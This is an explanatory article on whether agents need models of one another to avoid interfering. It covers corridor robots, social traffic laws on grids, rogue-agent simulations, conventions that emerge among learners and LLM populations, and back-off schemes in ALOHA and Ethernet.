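# Whether agents need models of each other to avoid interfering with each other

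## What interference is and what counts as a model of another agent

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, cars, radio transmitters or computer programs, acting in the same environment. Interference occurs when one agent's actions make another agent's task slower, harder or impossible, intentionally or not. Researchers have disagreed since at least the early 1990s about what agents need to avoid it. Many hold that an agent needs a model of the others, meaning a way to predict what they will do or infer what they want. Others hold that much less is enough, such as a traffic rule or a habit of waiting after a collision. The disagreement matters most in coexistence settings, where agents have separate goals and no common controller but could in principle all succeed.

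### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots enter a corridor from opposite ends. The corridor is just wide enough for them to pass, and each robot must keep to its own right or its own left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they meet head-on and neither gets through.

Each robot is an agent, meaning that it observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, such as "always keep right" or "keep right seven times in ten". A programmer can write the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, here 1 for getting through and 0 for a blockage, and a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Self-play means training an agent against or alongside copies of itself.

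An agent's best response is the policy that does best for it given the other agents' policies. The best response to a robot that keeps right is to keep right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The corridor has three equilibria. Both robots can keep right, both can keep left, or each can pick a side by tossing a fair coin. Agents in equilibrium can still interfere with each other often. The coin-tossing robots block each other half the time, but neither can do better by changing only its own policy, because either side works half the time against a coin-tosser.

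"Both keep right" is a convention, one of several workable patterns of behaviour that each agent follows because the others do. Self-play tends to produce conventions, but agents trained separately can learn incompatible ones. Suppose one workshop trains its robot alongside a copy and the robot learns to keep right, while another workshop's robot, trained the same way, learns to keep left. Each robot performs perfectly in training, but the two block each other every time they meet.

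### Competing for a resource and undoing each other's work

Crossing paths is one way for robots to interfere with each other. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) also lists bottlenecks and cases where one robot removes an object that another needs. *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Mataric's MIT doctoral thesis based on experiments with up to 20 small mobile robots, sorts interference by its cause. Resource competition arises when several agents want the same space, object or information. It occurs even among identical agents with identical goals, and it increases as the group grows. Goal competition arises when agents have clashing goals or subgoals, so that one agent undoes another's work. A robot that closes doors to save heat and a robot that props them open for deliveries are in goal competition, even if both serve the same building manager.

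Competition for space and competition between goals need different remedies. A queue can settle which robot uses a doorway first without anyone knowing why the robots want to go through it. Queueing doesn't resolve the conflict over closing the doors, because the first robot will still close them when its turn comes. Mataric observed that research on goal competition usually has agents predict each other's goals, and kept such competition to a minimum by giving all the robots the same goals. The thesis showed that robots without explicit models of each other could follow, flock and gather pucks as a group. This is good evidence that agents can manage competition for space without such models, but weaker evidence that they can manage conflicting goals.

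### What an agent can know about another

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction of the other agent's next action, type of behaviour or goal. A slightly broader definition is more useful for comparing very different systems. In this definition, a model is anything inside an agent that yields a prediction of what another agent will do, wants or believes, so knowledge about others comes in degrees.

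| Degree of knowledge | What a robot in the corridor has | Is it a model? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A programmed path and no sensors | No |
| Sensing that something is there | A signal that an object is one metre ahead | No |
| Predicting its movement | An estimate of which side the object will be on in two seconds | Yes |
| Inferring its goal | An estimate that the other robot is heading for the charging point | Yes |
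| Reasoning about its reasoning | An estimate of which side the other robot expects it to take | Yes |

The last two rows are cases of theory of mind, the psychologists' term for a model that attributes goals and beliefs to another agent.

Sensing can be enough for an agent to respond to others of its kind. Mataric argued that a robot in a group must respond differently to other robots than to walls, but that it needs no idea of what the other robots are to do so. Slime mould builds multi-celled structures by reacting to the concentration of slime that its own kind produces.

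The simplest way to predict another agent's actions is to count its past ones. In fictitious play, which game theorists introduced in 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has so far. A robot that has seen another keep right in eight of ten meetings assigns "right" a probability of 0.8 and keeps right. The method's weakness is the assumption that the other's habits won't change. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods generally assumed fixed behaviour because tracking an agent that is itself learning is much harder.

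Inferring a goal is more complicated. One method in the survey, by Ramírez and Geffner, starts from a list of possible goals and keeps those for which the actions seen so far fit into an optimal plan. If the other robot has already driven past the loading bay, the method removes the loading bay from the list. Knowing the robot's goal lets an observer predict where it will end up, even in a corridor where nobody has watched it before, but often doesn't settle its next step. Inferring the goal can also take a lot of computation, because the number of hypotheses that fit the observations can grow exponentially when plans consist of sub-plans.

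At the highest degree, models contain other models. Gmytrasiewicz (1995) described an agent that represents its own decision as a table of payoffs and predicts the other agents' decisions by giving each of them a table too. The others may do the same, so the agent's model of another robot can contain that robot's model of the agent, and so on. This doesn't help in the corridor, because the payoffs for "both right" and "both left" are equal at every level. A robot that reasons from the payoffs alone can't choose between them, so something else has to break the tie, such as a shared history or a rule.

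Models can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a separate component built to predict other agents, while an implicit model is predictive information that a policy has picked up through training. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compared the two approaches in neural networks that learned to play against changing opponents. With an explicit model, it is not always clear how a learning policy should use the separate predictions. An agent that only maximises its reward avoids this problem because it never has to identify the opponent's strategy. In the paper's experiments, adding explicit modelling to the network's task brought only limited improvement. An agent designed without a prediction module may therefore still have a model. To find out, researchers must look for predictive information inside the trained network, or change the partner and measure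 the effect on performance.

Finally, the designer may know things that the agent does not, so a system that works "without models" may rely on modelling that somebody did beforehand. A programmer who writes "keep right" into a robot does so because she expects other programmers to do the same, but the robot contains only the rule, with no prediction about other robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz separated what the designer knows from what the robot knows. In their account, designers choose the law, but their choice is limited by whether the robots can detect each other, and at what distance. They compared this with a ban on litter, which presupposes that people can recognise litter and public places. Mataric's robots likewise had no explicit expectations about one another, but they all ran similar control programs, and their designer could rely on that similarity.

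### Three ways to manage without a model

Fixing rules in advance is the oldest alternative to modeling other agents in this literature. Shoham and Tennenholtz placed it between two extremes. At one extreme, a single programmer writes the code for every robot and works out all the interactions. That was unrealistic even for the project they had in mind, a Stanford building where a hundred or so robots would come and go, each programmed by a different member of the department. At the other extreme, everyone programs freely and the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, either through a central supervisor, which may be overwhelmed by requests, or by negotiation, which may be needed at every step. A social law restricts all agents' actions in advance so that each can pursue its goals whatever the others do within the law. For example, "keep right" rules out every plan that uses the left side,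 but it ensures that law-abiding robots never meet head-on.

Back-off means waiting or slowing down after detecting interference, without identifying who caused it. Suppose the two robots retreat after each blockage and each toss a coin to choose the next side. They get through on half of all attempts, so they need two attempts on average. They need only a signal that something went wrong. Because back-off starts only after interference has happened, it is acceptable when the result is a late parcel but not when two cars could collide at speed.

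The remaining alternative is to change the agent's objective. Designers can reward a robot for its own success plus some fraction of the success of others, which gives it a reason not to park in a doorway while it sorts its parcels. This does not help in the corridor, because each robot already does best when both get through, and the changed reward does not determine which side it should take. Concern for others helps when an agent would otherwise gain, or lose nothing, by being in the way. The agent must then estimate how much it hinders the others. It needs a model of them if that estimate depends on their goals, but not if a crude measure such as "leave their options open" is enough.

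### How much knowledge is enough

*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) specifies precisely what an agent must know about a partner to act optimally. It defines two of the partner's policies as strategically equivalent if they have the same set of best responses. An agent doesn't need to tell equivalent policies apart, because the same responses are optimal for both.

In the example game, player X chooses row A or B, player Y chooses column C, D or E, and both receive the number in the chosen cell.

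| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Y chooses columns C, D and E with probabilities *c*, *d* and *e*, which add up to 1. Row A then earns *c* + *e* on average, which equals 1 − *d*, and row B earns *d*. So X's best response is A if *d* is below one half, B if *d* is above one half, and either row if *d* is exactly one half. Y has infinitely many policies, but to choose a best response, X only needs to know which of these three cases applies. How Y divides its other choices between C and E makes no difference. For example, A is the best response whether Y plays C, D and E with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0 or with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

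Equivalent policies need not be equally good for X. Row A earns X 1 if Y never plays D, and 0.7 if Y plays D three times in ten. A is the best response in both cases, so X needs to know the difference only to forecast the outcome. Lauffer and colleagues proved that these classes are as coarse as they can be. An agent that groups policies from different classes together no longer knows its full set of best responses.

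Their example is a driver called Alice, who needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, that they stop at red lights, and how they take turns at stop signs. She doesn't need to know where they are going, whether their cars have manual gearboxes, or exactly how they move the pedals. What she needs to know is how other drivers behave, and she can know this without forming any view of their minds. Inferring another driver's goal is useful to her only if it helps her place that driver's policy in the right class.

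The corridor fits the same scheme. Policies that make "right" more likely than "left" form one class, policies that make "left" more likely form another, and policies that make them equally likely form a third. A keep-right law puts every robot that obeys it in the first class, so the designers have supplied the one relevant fact in advance. With back-off, the robots never learn the class, and some of their attempts fail as a result.

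Someone has to know the payoffs and compute the best responses before drawing the classes. This is feasible for small games and for the simulated cooking tasks that Lauffer and colleagues also analysed, but hard to imagine for a city street. The standard also requires optimal play, and agents can often settle for less. Near the boundary between classes, a mistake reduces the payoff only slightly. If *d* is 0.51 and X wrongly chooses A, X earns 0.49 instead of 0.51.

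### The case for knowing less

If much information about others is irrelevant, collecting it is at best a waste. The computer scientist Edmund Durfee went further in *Blissful Ignorance* (1995), arguing that ignorance can improve coordination. An agent might want to know about the others, how they see themselves, how they see it, and so on, until it has more knowledge than it can reason about. He pointed out that much practical work on multi-agent systems consists of ways to keep agents selectively ignorant. In a later seminar at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he also cited the effort and delays involved in keeping everyone informed, and concluded that cooperating agents can "arguably benefit from intentionally knowing less about each other".

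Durfee (2001) explains in *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies* that if each of *n* agents has *b* possible actions, there are *bⁿ* joint actions to consider. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 9,765,625 joint actions. Even if the agents divide the search equally, each must examine almost a million combinations for a single step.

Predicting what another agent will do can do harm even when the prediction takes no time or computation. Suppose the first robot has kept right, the second has kept left, and they have blocked each other. Each now predicts that the other will repeat itself and moves to match. The first goes left, the second goes right, and they block each other again. The same thing will happen on every later attempt. Another layer of reasoning does not help, because if each expects the other to switch, both stay where they are. If only one robot had made predictions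 while the other kept to its side, they would have passed at the second attempt. *Be Patient and Tolerate Imprecision* also considers reluctance to change course, which it calls inertia. It identifies inertia and the precision of coordination that the task demands as two factors that control coordination among agents acting on local knowledge. Additional knowledge can help or hinder, depending on these two factors.

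In the 2001 article, Durfee credits social laws with freeing law-abiding agents from worry about each other's goals and plans. But he finds such simple arrangements less adequate when agents are versatile. A specialised machine is easy to anticipate, whereas an agent that decides for itself what to pursue and how may do too many things for anyone to prepare for them all. Durfee considers awareness of such an agent's plans paramount, even when agents only have to stay out of each other's way. On this account, the need for a model depends on how varied the other agents' behaviour is, so a law that works for delivery robots may not work for general-purpose ones.

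### Three meanings of "need"

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions about whether agents need models of each other.

In the corridor, an agent does not need a model of the other agent to avoid harm. A robot that stops whenever its sensor registers an object, and can stop in time, will never run into anything. But it may stay stopped in front of the other robot until its battery runs out.

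A further question is whether an agent needs a model of other agents to avoid harm efficiently. Durfee gives the example of a road junction, where designers may require only that cars do not crash, or may also require that no driver waits longer than a set time. The second requirement is harder to meet, and an arrangement that prevents crashes can still leave drivers waiting far beyond the limit. Evidence that a group of agents had no collisions therefore shows little about their efficiency unless it includes figures for delay, detours or unfinished work.

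Agents may have more need of models when they are strangers to each other. Two robots from the same workshop can rely on a common rule or on having trained together, but robots from different workshops may have neither. Albrecht and Stone make their strongest claim for modelling in this kind of case, calling it a key requirement for effective collaboration where agents have no protocols for coordination and communication. Their claim is about collaboration, in which agents pursue something together, and strangers who only want to get past each other may not need as much. A widely shared convention may be enough, provided that they all follow it.

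## Robots that follow traffic laws on a grid

Two robots in a corridor need only a "keep right" rule to avoid each other. In their 1995 article on social laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out what traffic rules can achieve in a warehouse or supermarket, where paths cross and many robots have separate tasks. They modelled the building as an *n* × *n* grid with *m* robots on it. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. Occasionally a robot receives a new target square, which it must reach without a collision while using as little time or energy as possible. An ordinary move takes one unit of time and one of energy. The first move after a stop takes more, *c* units of each, because the robot has to start moving again.

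### The laws and their guarantees

Law 1 is for robots that sense nothing. They all follow one closed loop that snakes through the rows and returns up the rightmost column, passing through every square once. Every robot moves one square at every step, so the gaps between robots never change, and robots that start on different squares never meet. A robot reaches any target in fewer than *n*² steps. It may need nearly that many even to reach an adjacent square, because the square just behind it on the loop is almost a full circuit away.

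Law 2 is for robots that can see others on adjacent squares. It also assumes that the number of robots, *m*, is small, of order √*n*, or about ten robots on a grid 100 squares wide. A coarse grid of lanes divides the building into blocks of 2*m* by 2*m* squares. Traffic on the lanes is one-way, and neighbouring lanes run in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may make only a small fixed number of turns before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its target.

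Inside a block, every robot follows the same routine. It enters at the lower left, drives along the bottom row and pauses for slightly more than 2*n* steps, which gives the other robots time to finish their journeys. Then it crosses to the opposite corner of the block. It may choose its own route, so it can pass through its target, but it must take exactly 4*m* − 2 steps, the length of the shortest path. Every step therefore brings it one square closer to the corner. Two robots that set off at different times are always at different distances from the corner, so they cannot be on the same square. The robot then leaves the block along a fixed path.

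Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that robots obeying Law 2 never collide and that a robot can reach any target in *t* + 2*n* steps, plus terms that become negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. Here *t* is the number of steps the robot would need if it were alone. The robot pauses during the 2*n* steps and can switch off its engine, so for distant targets the law adds little to its energy use. If restarting is easy, the designer can leave out the pause. Under the resulting Law 3, a robot takes about *ct* steps, or about 150 steps for a target 100 steps away if *c* is 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that building robots that accelerate quickly might matter more than building a sophisticated communication scheme.

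Law 5 is for crowded grids, where *m* is smaller than *n* but of the same order. It treats the whole grid as a single block. The robots cross from the bottom right to the top left by any shortest route that stays out of the top row, then return along the top row and down the right-hand column. Reaching each target takes at most 4*n* steps. A robot with several targets may need several circuits, because one crossing can't always pass through all of them.

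The table compares the guarantees for a grid 100 squares wide and a target 100 steps away, ignoring lower-order terms.

| Law | Robots on the grid | What each robot senses | Steps to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | Fewer than 100 | Nothing | Up to about 10,000 |
| Law 2 | About 10 | Robots on adjacent squares | About 300 |
| Law 5 | Fewer than 100 | Nothing | About 400 |

Law 5 is about 25 times faster than Law 1, although its robots know no more about each other. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a better law, not better sensors. Sensing saves perhaps another 100 steps in this example, and only when there are few robots.

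### Where the knowledge of the others went

Under these laws, no robot needs to know where another is going. A robot waiting at a junction under Law 2 relies on the robot that arrived first to move on, which that robot will do wherever it is going. The robots still have to plan, and one with several errands can choose their order by criteria that neither the designer nor the other robots know.

Shoham and Tennenholtz explained the role of the law with the example of a car predicting what will happen if it turns left at an intersection. If it knows the position and next action of every other car, it can predict the result exactly. If it knows nothing about them, it can predict only that it will either complete the turn or crash. With traffic rules in force, it can predict that it will complete the turn, even if it can't predict what the other cars will do.

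The designer of Law 2 still had to work out how robots with any combination of targets could meet, and choose lanes and priorities that make every such meeting harmless. The designer also had to know roughly how many robots there would be, since the size of the blocks and the length of the pause depend on *m*. The only other assumption about the robots is that they all obey the law. Traffic codes for real cars and file locks for coding agents also shift the work of anticipating other agents from the agents to a designer.

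### What makes a law useful, and how hard it is to find one

For the general case, Shoham and Tennenholtz defined a constraint as a pair (*a*, *φ*), which forbids action *a* in every state where condition *φ* holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. A legal plan assigns an action to every state and never picks a forbidden one. The designer marks some states as focal, meaning that agents may start there or want to get there. A law is useful if, for any two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, there is a legal plan such that every execution starting in *s*₁ passes through *s*₂. Requiring this of every execution is demanding because an action can have several outcomes depending on what the other agents do, and the plan has to work for all of them.

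A traffic law can be too loose or too strict. A law with few restrictions leaves each robot many actions but makes their results uncertain, because the other robots have many actions too. A stricter law makes the results more certain but leaves each robot fewer actions to plan with. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent every collision but would also keep the robots from reaching their targets.

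Finding a useful law is NP-complete. Checking a proposed law takes time that grows as a fixed power of the number of states, but no known method for finding one is always that fast. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a law. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Each condition becomes a stretch of road. An agent can pass the example stretch by taking action *x*, but only if the law forbids the action "not *x*". A law that lets an agent travel the whole road must therefore assign true or false to the variables it uses, which solves the puzzle.

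A designer needs to find a law only once, before the robots start work, so the result is less discouraging than it looks. Some kinds of problem are also easy. *Determination of social laws for multi-agent mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives a fast method for robots that cannot see each other. It works on any road network that stays connected when any one junction is removed. The algorithm numbers the junctions and lets robots drive only from lower numbers to higher ones, and from the highest back to the start. It sets a speed for each road so that a robot always reaches junction 5, for example, exactly five time units after leaving the start, whichever route it took. Robots that set off one time unit apart therefore never arrive at a junction together. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of roads, so the designer can run the algorithm again if the network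 changes. However, robots may have to drive slowly along a short road between junctions with very different numbers.

When several laws are useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed preferring minimal ones. A useful law is minimal if dropping any of its restrictions would make it no longer useful. For robots on a circular assembly line, a law that makes every robot move clockwise at every step prevents collisions and gets each robot to any station within one circuit, but it leaves the robots nothing to decide. A minimal law gives them as much freedom as is safe, which helps if their goals or surroundings change. Finding one is also hard in general, because relaxing a given law is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also pointed out that a robot with a faulty sensor can break a law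 unintentionally, and that the law's guarantees then no longer hold.

### Robots that break the law

Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their article by asking how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents. Southey tested this in simulation in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, using a slightly modified Law 2. Eight law-abiding robots shared a 48-by-48 grid with one rogue for ten million steps, and each received a new target whenever it reached its current one. Southey tried six kinds of rogue. The table gives figures for a typical law-abiding robot.

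| Rogue | What it does | Targets reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63,402 | 0 |
| Chaotic | Moves at random | 63,329 | 6,022 |
| Corpse | Obeys the law but keeps breaking down | 60,712 | 0 |
| Anarchist | Parks in the middle of a junction | 1 | 0 |
| Stalker | Chases another robot and rams it | 63,292 | 12,063 |
| Cutthroat | Takes the shortest path whatever is in the way | 63,300 | 2,004 |
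| Gentleman | Takes the shortest path but avoids other robots | 63,377 | 0 |

Collisions did no damage in the simulation, so the law would hold up less well with real machines than the rows with thousands of collisions suggest. The Anarchist did by far the most harm. The collision count stayed at zero throughout, but within 300 steps every other robot had tried to pass through the blocked junction and was stuck there. The law caused this standstill because it required the robots to wait and gave them no way to stop waiting.

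The Gentleman looks two squares in every direction and marks each square that another robot could enter at the next step. If the direct way to its target is unmarked, it goes that way. If not, it tries another direction, and if every direction is marked it stays put, which is safe because law-abiding robots never enter an occupied square. It reached 313,870 targets, almost five times as many as the robots that obeyed the law, and had no collisions even in runs of a billion steps. The Cutthroat reached only slightly more targets, 318,122, and hit another robot about once for every twenty targets.

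The Gentleman benefits greatly from its explicit model of the other robots, but the model works because the others obey the law. A robot on a one-way lane can only move to one square or stay where it is, so the Gentleman has few squares to mark as dangerous. The experiment shows that a law can make other robots easy to model, and that a robot that models them then has a reason to break the law. Southey noted that a second rogue would be harder to predict and would force the Gentleman to treat many more squares as dangerous, so the experiment does not show that a grid full of Gentlemen would outperform a grid with a law.

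Southey's figures also show that the lower-order terms can matter a lot on a small grid. The Cutthroat needed about 31 steps per target. Law-abiding robots needed 158 and drove 129 squares, about four times the shortest distance, although Law 2 should make energy use nearly optimal on large grids. With nine robots on 2,304 squares, conflicts would have been rare even without the law.

Briggs and Cook proposed ranking the rules by importance so that a stuck robot can drop the least important ones until it can move. Southey doubted that this would help much, because most guarantees vanish once robots start dropping rules. Southey instead proposed using the law's limit on how long a robot should have to wait. A robot that has waited longer can conclude that some robot is disobeying the law. It may then leave its prescribed route and drive around the obstacle, predicting the movements of nearby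 robots as the Gentleman does, until it is back on course. Robots therefore need a model of the others only when the law fails. Southey expected this scheme to cope with parked robots but not with moving rogues, which a central authority might have to identify or punish.

### Laws that self-interested agents keep

A designer who can't punish offenders can look for a law that nobody gains by breaking. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) studies such laws for pairs of cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible result. A law is stable if no forbidden action guarantees an agent a higher payoff than the law does, as long as the other agent obeys it. All permitted actions must also guarantee the same payoff, so that an agent has no reason to disregard any of them.

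A law that permits several actions can be stable where no convention is. Suppose two investors can each choose among options A, B, C and D, and each earns a reasonable return if both stay with A and B. If a convention requires the first investor to choose A, the second can profit at the first's expense by choosing D, and if it requires B, the second can do so by choosing C. But D does badly against B, and C does badly against A. A law that only forbids C and D leaves the second investor unsure whether the first will choose A or B, which makes both C and D too risky.

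This law works because the investors can't predict each other. If the second investor had a good enough model of the first to tell when A was coming, it would gain by breaking the law. Better models would then cause the interference that the law prevents.

Some games have no stable law, such as one where one agent always wants to match the other's choice and the other always wants to differ. Deciding whether a game has a stable law is NP-complete, whereas checking for a stable convention is easy. Southey's results for the Gentleman suggest that Law 2 isn't stable either, although Southey measured average results and Tennenholtz defines stability by worst cases.

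### Checking and generating laws by computer

Designers also make mistakes, and a law that looks sensible can lead to a deadlock in a situation they overlooked. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, showed how to find such situations automatically. STRIPS is a standard language for planning problems that describes each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it makes true or false. Their program looks for a set of plans, one for each agent, that each succeed alone but fail when carried out together in some order. If none exists, the law is robust in the sense that agents pursuing their own goals can't interfere with each other. A stricter test assumes that all the other agents want only to stop one agent from reaching its goal.

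They demonstrated the method on a junction where cars arrive from four sides and drive straight on. Without a law, the program found a crash. They then made cars wait whenever the next space was occupied, and the program found a deadlock. They added a rule that a car about to enter must yield to one on its right, and the program found another deadlock, in which four cars arrive together and each waits for its neighbour. Under the final law, only cars from the north and south yield, and no car enters while the junction is blocked. This law passed the milder test, but it would fail the stricter one because a hostile driver could enter the junction and stop there, like the Anarchist. Each check took a fraction of a second.

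*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses the same check to guide a search for a law. The search starts with no restrictions and forbids one action at a time. With 800 possible actions, there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible laws, too many to try one by one. But whenever a law fails the check, the check produces an example of plans that clash, and any robust law must forbid at least one action in that example. If the example contains 30 actions, the program has 30 candidates to try next instead of 800. The program also abandons any law that stops an agent from reaching its goal even when alone.

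With a limit of half an hour per search, the various versions of the program settled 22 of 91 test problems, including four where they proved that no robust law exists. Many of the solutions were long lists of individual prohibitions, some with more than 100 entries, and unlike "keep right" they apply to only one problem. In later work, *Learning-Based Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* uses machine learning to speed up the search, and *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2023) extends the checks from true-or-false facts to quantities.

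### Conventions without a designer

All these methods need someone who can describe the agents and their surroundings in advance. If nobody can, or if the population keeps changing, agents may still arrive at a common rule by themselves. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies how this happens when agents meet in random pairs. In the basic game, each agent chooses one of two actions. Both receive 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't, much like the robots in the corridor.

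Under a rule called highest cumulative reward, each agent adds up the rewards it has received from each action and chooses the action with the higher total. Suppose a robot gets 1 for passing and −1 for being blocked. If it has kept right three times, passing once and being blocked twice, and has kept left once and passed, its totals are −1 for right and 1 for left, so it keeps left next time. It does not need to know what the other robots want, how they choose or even which robot it has met. Once a majority keeps left, keeping left earns more on average, so the rest start keeping left too.

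Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in a class of simple games, agents using this rule eventually all settle on the same action. They also derived a minimum time for this that applies to any learning rule. An agent can't learn from meetings until it has had one, and with 100 agents paired at random, it takes about 260 meetings on average before every agent has had one. Shoham and Tennenholtz also used simulations to measure how quickly the convention forms, varying how much the agents remember and how often they reconsider their choice.

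Agents learn the convention from failed meetings, so they keep getting in each other's way until it has formed. A designed law avoids this interference. The basic game is also an easy case, because the agents don't care which action they choose as long as they agree. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* examined agents that use reinforcement learning to resolve conflicts. Conventions emerged there too, but their stability and efficiency depended on the agents' payoffs.

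Language models can also form conventions without a designer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran populations of 24 agents, all based on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents met and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Their scores rose if the names matched and fell if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five meetings, including its partners' choices, but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The researchers tested four models released in 2023 and 2024. With three of them, the whole population was using one name within 15 population rounds, each covering many meetings. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

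These agents knew more than the robots that only added up rewards. They saw what their partners had chosen and were instructed to consider the history step by step and predict a player's next move. The experiment therefore shows that a convention can form without a designer, but it doesn't show that one can form without models of others. Still, the agents may not have needed elaborate reasoning about their partners, because a simple mathematical model of agents that remember names from past meetings closely reproduced the course of the experiments.

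The populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no significant preference in their first choice. The bias arose from the interaction between agents, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it. This is harmless for names, but the same process could favour a convention that suits the agents and inconveniences others.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a name other than the established one. A large enough group of these agents could overturn the convention. In earlier theoretical work that they cite, the required share was between 10 and 40 percent of the population, and in an experiment with human participants it was about 25 percent. On Southey's grid, one rogue robot in a group of nine could stop all traffic, but it could not change the law because the robots did not learn from each other.

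## Transmitters that share a channel and back off after collisions

Robots on a grid can follow a traffic law because a designer has worked out in advance where they might meet. Computers that share a radio channel or a cable are harder to plan for because nobody knows when the next message will be ready. If two of them transmit at once, the signals garble each other and neither message arrives. But the senders can detect this by listening to the channel or noticing that no reply comes, and resending a message takes little effort. So since the early 1970s, engineers have let such collisions happen and concentrated on what each sender should do next.

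### From ALOHA to Ethernet

The ALOHA system at the University of Hawaii began linking remote terminals to a central computer by radio in June 1971. All the terminals sent on one channel, in bursts of about 30 milliseconds called packets. A terminal transmits as soon as its user has finished a line of text, and the central station acknowledges every packet that arrives intact (Abramson, 1973, *Packet Switching with Satellites*). A terminal that gets no acknowledgement within a set time sends the packet again. The delay before resending has to vary at random, or the same two packets would keep colliding. A terminal has no information about how many others there are or which of them it has collided with.

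This simplicity wastes most of the channel's capacity. Suppose the terminals together start an average of *G* packets, including repeats, per packet time (the time it takes to send one packet). A packet gets through only if no other packet starts while it is being sent or in the packet time before that, a window of two packet times. If packets start at random, the probability of this is *e*^(−2*G*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the channel delivers *G* × *e*^(−2*G*) packets per packet time. This reaches its maximum of 1/(2*e*) at *G* = ½, which is about 18 percent of what the channel could carry if packets followed each other without gaps. If new packets arrive faster than this, repeats cause collisions, the collisions cause more repeats, and the backlog grows without limit.

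Capacity doubles when a shared clock divides time into slots one packet long and terminals start sending only at the beginning of a slot. Packets then overlap completely or not at all, which shortens the period in which a collision can occur to one packet time. The channel delivers *G* × *e*^(−*G*) packets per slot, with a maximum of 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, at *G* = 1. The terminals still have no information about each other, so the improvement comes from the rule, as it did with the better traffic laws on the grid.

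*Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes a network at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center that joined about 100 computers along a kilometre of cable. Its stations listen before they send and wait while another packet is passing, so collisions can occur only at the start of a packet, before its signal has reached every station. Collisions are common when several stations have been waiting for the same packet to end, because they all start at once. Each sender also compares the signal on the cable with the one it is sending. If they differ, it stops, briefly jams the cable so the other senders also detect the collision, and waits a random time before trying again.

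In binary exponential back-off, the average wait doubles after each collision. In a simple version, two stations that have collided each pick one of the next two slots at random, where a slot is now the short time it takes to detect a collision. With probability 1/2 they pick the same slot and collide again. Otherwise the station with the earlier slot transmits, and the other hears it and waits. They pick from four slots after a second collision and eight after a third, so the probability of colliding again falls to 1/4 and then 1/8. The probability that all three retries fail is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. It would be 1/8 if they kept choosing between two slots, like the coin-tossing robots in the corridor.

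Doubling the range of possible delays matters more when many stations are competing. If 50 stations choose between two slots, they almost certainly collide, but each collision spreads their next attempts over a longer period until one station has a slot to itself. A station's count of recent collisions is therefore a rough estimate of traffic. It is also a prediction of sorts, since a station that has collided five times acts as if the next slot will probably be busy. But the estimate describes the stations as a group, and each station discards it when it moves on to its next packet.

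Metcalfe and Boggs calculated how much of the time the cable would carry good packets if a given number of stations always had a packet waiting.

| Stations waiting | 4,096-bit packets | 512-bit packets | 48-bit packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| 256 | 98.0% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

The calculation assumes that each of *Q* waiting stations transmits in a slot with the optimal probability, 1/*Q*. Real stations don't have the value of *Q* and only approximate this probability by backing off, so they are somewhat less efficient. The number of stations affects efficiency much less than packet length does. Detecting a collision takes 16 microseconds and sending a 4,096-bit packet takes about 1,365, so an aborted attempt wastes little more than 1 percent of a packet's time. A 48-bit packet takes only as long as a slot, and efficiency falls to that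 of slotted ALOHA.

### Sharing a link without knowing who else is on it

On long-distance networks, senders mostly interfere by overfilling the queue in front of a shared link. The queue delays everybody's packets, and when it is full the equipment discards some. Senders therefore have to decide how fast to transmit, as well as when. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) studies what senders can achieve with a single bit of feedback that indicates whether the link is overloaded. In its model, senders don't know each other's rates, how many senders there are, or the capacity of the link.

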